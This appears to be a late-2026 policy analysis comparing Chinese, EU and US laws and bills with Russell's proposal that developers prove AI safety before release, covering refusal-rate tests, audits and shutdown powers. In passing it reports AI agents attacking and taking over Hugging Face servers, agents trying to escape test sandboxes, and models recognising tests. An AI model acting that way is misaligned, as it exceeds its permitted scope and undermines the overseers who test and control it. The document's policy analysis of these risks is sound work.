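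A lock in new chips would not affect those already in use, and it would need the agreement of every country that makes advanced chips. Until then, a national rule would stop a country's developers from publishing dangerous weights but not its citizens from downloading a foreign model. The rule would still reduce the number of dangerous models available, and would matter most if that country's developers were the furthest ahead.

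### When the demonstration is due

Russell usually calls for proof of safety "before release", but the most serious incidents of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at AISI, happened during testing. A company that had to prove safety only by the day of release would have broken no rule in either case, and might even have been running the tests to collect that proof.

Medicine offers a better model here than the phrase "FDA for AI" suggests. A drug company must submit its plans to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA can stop the trial. Regulators could apply the same idea to AI, with a separate demonstration at each point where the possible harm increases:

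| Before the developer | It could show | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| trains a much more capable model | plans for containment and monitoring, and results from earlier models | The new model does not exist yet |
| gives agents tools in training or tests | that experts failed to break out of the sandbox, and that staff can stop every run | Agents may find flaws that the experts missed |
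| lets its staff use the model | test results and a record of incidents in training | The model may recognise tests |
| releases the model | all of this, with results from limited use | Outsiders will use it differently and attack it |

The first two demonstrations mainly concern the developer's precautions, because there is no finished model to examine. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that their *plans* keep risks within acceptable limits. They also want outside auditors to have access from the start of development, and governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* also concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules about the development process.

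Companies carry out many training runs and abandon most of their experiments, so starting earlier and reviewing each one would slow research that endangers nobody. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggest requirements that take effect automatically when a model reaches a certain level of ability. But somebody has to notice that it has reached that level, and a regulator cannot see a model that exists only on a company's own servers.

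Proposals from the autumn of 2026 try to fill that gap. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. California has proposed independent monitors inside the laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The monitors would need to watch agents in real time. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a monitor who relied on the company's reports would have learned of the attack no sooner.

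## What laws and bills require before release

Most of the main AI laws in China, the European Union and the United States require something from developers before release, such as a report, a test or a written plan. None requires developers to prove before release that their systems will not cross stated red lines, which is what Russell proposes. Four questions help to compare these laws: what must the developer show, to whom, to what standard, and who bears the burden of proof?

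A duty to publish is much weaker than a duty to prove safety, because a company can comply by reporting that its model is dangerous and then releasing it. An audit adds a check that the company did what it promised. Under a duty to prove safety, the company may not release the model until the evidence is good enough.

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must show before release | To whom | Standard | Who bears the burden of proof |
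|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | Results of a security assessment | The Cyberspace Administration | Fixed pass marks on sampled questions | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | A risk assessment and, under the Code, a decision that the risk is acceptable | The European Commission's AI Office | Criteria that the developer sets | The developer for the assessment, the Commission for restricting a model |
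| California's SB 53 (in force) | A safety framework and a report on the model | The public | The developer's own framework | The state, which must prove a violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | The developer's own framework | The state |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Similar publications, with a yearly audit that is not tied to release | The public and an auditor | The developer's own framework | The state |
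| California's November recommendations (not law) | Results of independent tests at every stage | Licensed testers and the state | State standards, still to be written | The developer for the tests, the state for an emergency shutdown |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (not law) | That it is taking part in government tests | The US Department of Energy | No pass mark | Nobody has to prove safety or danger |
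| FRONTIER Act, July version (not law) | A report on the model | The public | For the largest developers, outside assessors judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, to stop a model |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not law) | Test results and a report | The public | No pass mark for release | The Commerce Department, before a judge |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing by law | – | – | – |

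### China's question banks

China has the system closest to approval before sale. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to assess the security of any service it offers to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the filing and may test the model. In practice, companies wait for officials to accept the filing before launching, so it works much like a licence.

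The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that set pass marks. Under that document, a company compiles at least 2,000 questions to test the content of the model's answers, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw questions at random from each set. To pass, the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 or more content questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of 300 or more questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of 300 or more it should answer. This last limit is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything.

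A model can pass the 95% threshold even if its long-run refusal rate is below 95%. If a model refuses exactly 285 of 300 forbidden questions, it passes, but a tester can be 95% confident only that it would answer fewer than about 8% of such questions. A model that refuses 93% of them in the long run would still pass about one time in ten.

Even a model that truly refuses 95% of forbidden questions will answer 5,000 a day if people ask it 100,000. That 5% failure rate is 500 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example of a rule against break-ins.

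The result also applies only to questions like those in the bank. The company writes the bank, so it can train the model on similar wording, and an attacker would use different wording. The questions must cover 31 risks, ranging from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A pass is therefore mainly evidence about what a chatbot will say, and provides almost no evidence about whether an agent will break into a computer.

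The Chinese measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, as OpenAI did with its research model.

### The EU lets the developer judge the risk

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties begin at different times. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act sorts AI systems by their intended use, bans some uses and regulates others with an approach taken from product safety law. A provider must show that its system meets the legal requirements before selling it for a high-risk use, such as certain uses in education and the courts. In many cases the provider may carry out this assessment itself. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

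This duty requires providers to demonstrate something before release, but many agents may fall outside it. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by what its provider intends it for, and an agent that can do almost any office task may have no specific intended purpose.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main US bills. Developers of these models must test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

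These duties do not specify how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with them. A company that signs it must set criteria in advance for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and leave a margin for error. It may release the model only if it concludes that the risks meet those criteria. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining its conclusion, normally by the time of release.

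This resembles a safety case in that the burden of proof is on the developer, but the developer also chooses the criteria and decides whether the model meets them, and the AI Office does not have to approve the decision. A developer can also decline to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give companies a reason to take the assessment seriously, since an official may later read it and disagree. However, a company can start selling a model before any official has read the assessment, and the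 Commission must then justify restricting the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act suits agents at all. They argue that it was designed for systems that have clear limits when a company releases them and whose risks then stay fairly stable. Their example is a vending machine business that Anthropic had its Claude model run. The first version lost money, and a later one did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An assessment based on its performance in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how it behaved at the newspaper.

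### State laws on publishing and audits

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model they release and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

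*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this. Legislators did not yet know which rules would work, so they let companies design their own precautions and required them to disclose the evidence, which could inform later laws. The approach suits a field in which companies have most of the expertise, but it makes the legal standard whatever each company has written. A company therefore violates the law if it breaks a strict framework once, but not if it follows a lax one.

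In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to build in a way to shut it down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size without considering where people would use them.

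New York's legislature passed a similar ban on release in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company complied with its duties, not whether its model is safe. If a company's framework allowed it to release an agent that left its permitted scope in up to 1 in 100 runs, and tests showed a rate of 1 in 200, the auditor would have to find that the company had followed its framework.

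Other states have done less. Tam describes Connecticut's law as narrower, focusing on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's bill for public safety plans and incident reports died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

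### California's plan for state standards

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on checking AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), signed on 18 September, gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations and until December 2027 to carry out the main requirements of AB 1405.

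He also asked them to study whether developers should have to use these organisations. They answered in November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. The state would write baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

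Because the tests would begin during training, they could also cover models that a company never releases.

How much developers would have to prove depends on standards that nobody has written yet. A standard could set a maximum rate for break-ins and forbid the release of any agent that exceeded it, which would be close to what Russell wants. It could instead require only that someone outside the company test for break-ins and report the result. That would improve on SB 53, which leaves the company in control of the test, but a model could fail and still go on sale.

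CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a suggestion that the state, rather than the companies, assign evaluators to models. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The state would also license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise.

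Another recommendation would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the present deadline, a company could discover an attack by its agents on the day it began and still report it long after it ended.

The recommendations have no legal force. State legislators can introduce bills once they return on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office. Some supporters want Newsom to call a special session before then. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in the same week, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

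### A federal test that nobody has to pass

In 2025 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make release conditional on government testing. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether a company sells access to them or publishes the weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test models for dangers such as loss of control and scheming, using attacks at least as strong as those it expects in real use. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request.

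The developer would have to take part in the programme to release the model, but the bill, as Biometric Update describes it, does not require the model to achieve any particular result. The department would give the developer a report on the risks. A company could still release its agent after learning from the report that the agent often tried to escape from test environments.

The bill could still lead to a stricter system. Testers with access to the weights could learn much more than outsiders usually can, which would give Congress better evidence for setting a pass mark. Within 360 days, the department would also have to propose a permanent system, with options such as certification and licensing.

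A developer that released a model without taking part would pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update, this would probably deter even the largest companies, but the minimum comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.7% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. How well the penalty worked as a deterrent would depend on how far above the minimum the government set it.

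### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, relies more on outside assessors. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risks before or at release. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. The largest would have to retain a licensed verification organisation that could see unredacted records at any time.

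A developer would count as very large only if it had both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would avoid outside assessment, and if its revenue were below $50 million, it would also avoid the framework and the audit. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods may allow developers to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

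The standard for assessors in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) is enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

With the figures from the earlier calculation about delay, $50 billion in benefits and a $16 trillion disaster, the standard would allow up to about a 0.3% chance of disaster. That is roughly 3,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that Russell takes from nuclear power, and the standard could allow an even greater risk for a more useful model. No developer or assessor can yet estimate such a chance reliably.

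Under the bill, assessors could recommend corrective action, but they could not block a release even if they thought the risk outweighed the benefits. A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, which would give it a reason to be strict. But only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model, and only on the ground of an imminent catastrophic risk.

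### Who must prove that a model is dangerous

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company that ignored the order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

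Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require more of the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. A company spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* described this as a way for the government to block dangerous releases. The bill would allow that, but a model would stay in use until the judge agreed.

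UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under California's recommendations, a state order to shut down a model would take effect at once, before any court reviewed it. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

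All three proposals require the authority to show that a model is dangerous, but they differ on whether the model keeps running during a dispute. This difference could decide the outcome, because AI agents can act quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

It is also doubtful whether officials could have used the federal powers in July. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials would have had to argue that the agents might soon do something far worse, without yet knowing whose agents they were. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, about as long as the whole attack lasted.

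Each of the two federal proposals would also make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier in the year without such a procedure. Anthropic therefore has a direct interest in what officials would have to prove next time, though a company can also reasonably ask for a clear process.

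### The White House's voluntary approach

Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that President Trump, after calling off one executive order on AI in May, signed another asking some companies to give the government 30 days to review their most advanced models before release. Such a review could reveal a serious flaw in time to fix it. But the order doesn't require companies to take part, and 30 days is a short time to test agents on long tasks.

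On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord places no legally enforceable duty on the companies, so it does not require them or the government to prove anything before a release.

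### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Any bill that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

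*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Trahan is now rewriting the bill, perhaps without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to build new AI. Neither change would require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

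A third change could matter more for Russell's proposal, because it would let a state require a demonstration of safety even if Congress did not. The July version would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It would therefore override much of SB 53 and block many of California's new recommendations. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan has not released the full text, and someone would still have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

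Technology companies prefer a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

A Democratic majority may not be enough to pass a law, because Trump's administration has rejected calls for more oversight and he could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house. If every member voted, that would be 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan's cooperation with Obernolte may therefore still matter, even though her party no longer needs him for a majority. States whose governor and legislature favour regulation do not face this obstacle, and California could act first.

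### How close the rules come to Russell's proposal

Russell's proposal requires a list of forbidden behaviours, a strict limit on how often they may occur, evidence from the developer and an official who can refuse permission to release. China has pass marks and officials who can block a release, but its tests concern what a chatbot says and its limits are loose. The EU requires evidence from the developer but lets the company set the limit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government the access it needs for serious tests, and Congress could add a pass mark by inserting one sentence.

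A strict pass mark would be easier to write into law than to meet, and at present it would amount to a ban on the most capable agents. This may be why legislators in California and New York, who considered banning dangerous releases, ended up requiring developers to publish information instead.

One of California's recommendations asks for something developers could already demonstrate. CalMatters reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. A regulator could define this precisely, for example by requiring every running copy to stop within ten minutes of an order, and an outside tester could check it without warning. OpenAI's slow response to the alert of 19 July showed that the requirement is not trivial.

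A shutdown test would show that a developer can stop an agent after noticing that it is behaving badly, but not that the agent behaves well. The developer of an open-weight model could not pass such a test for copies on other people's computers.
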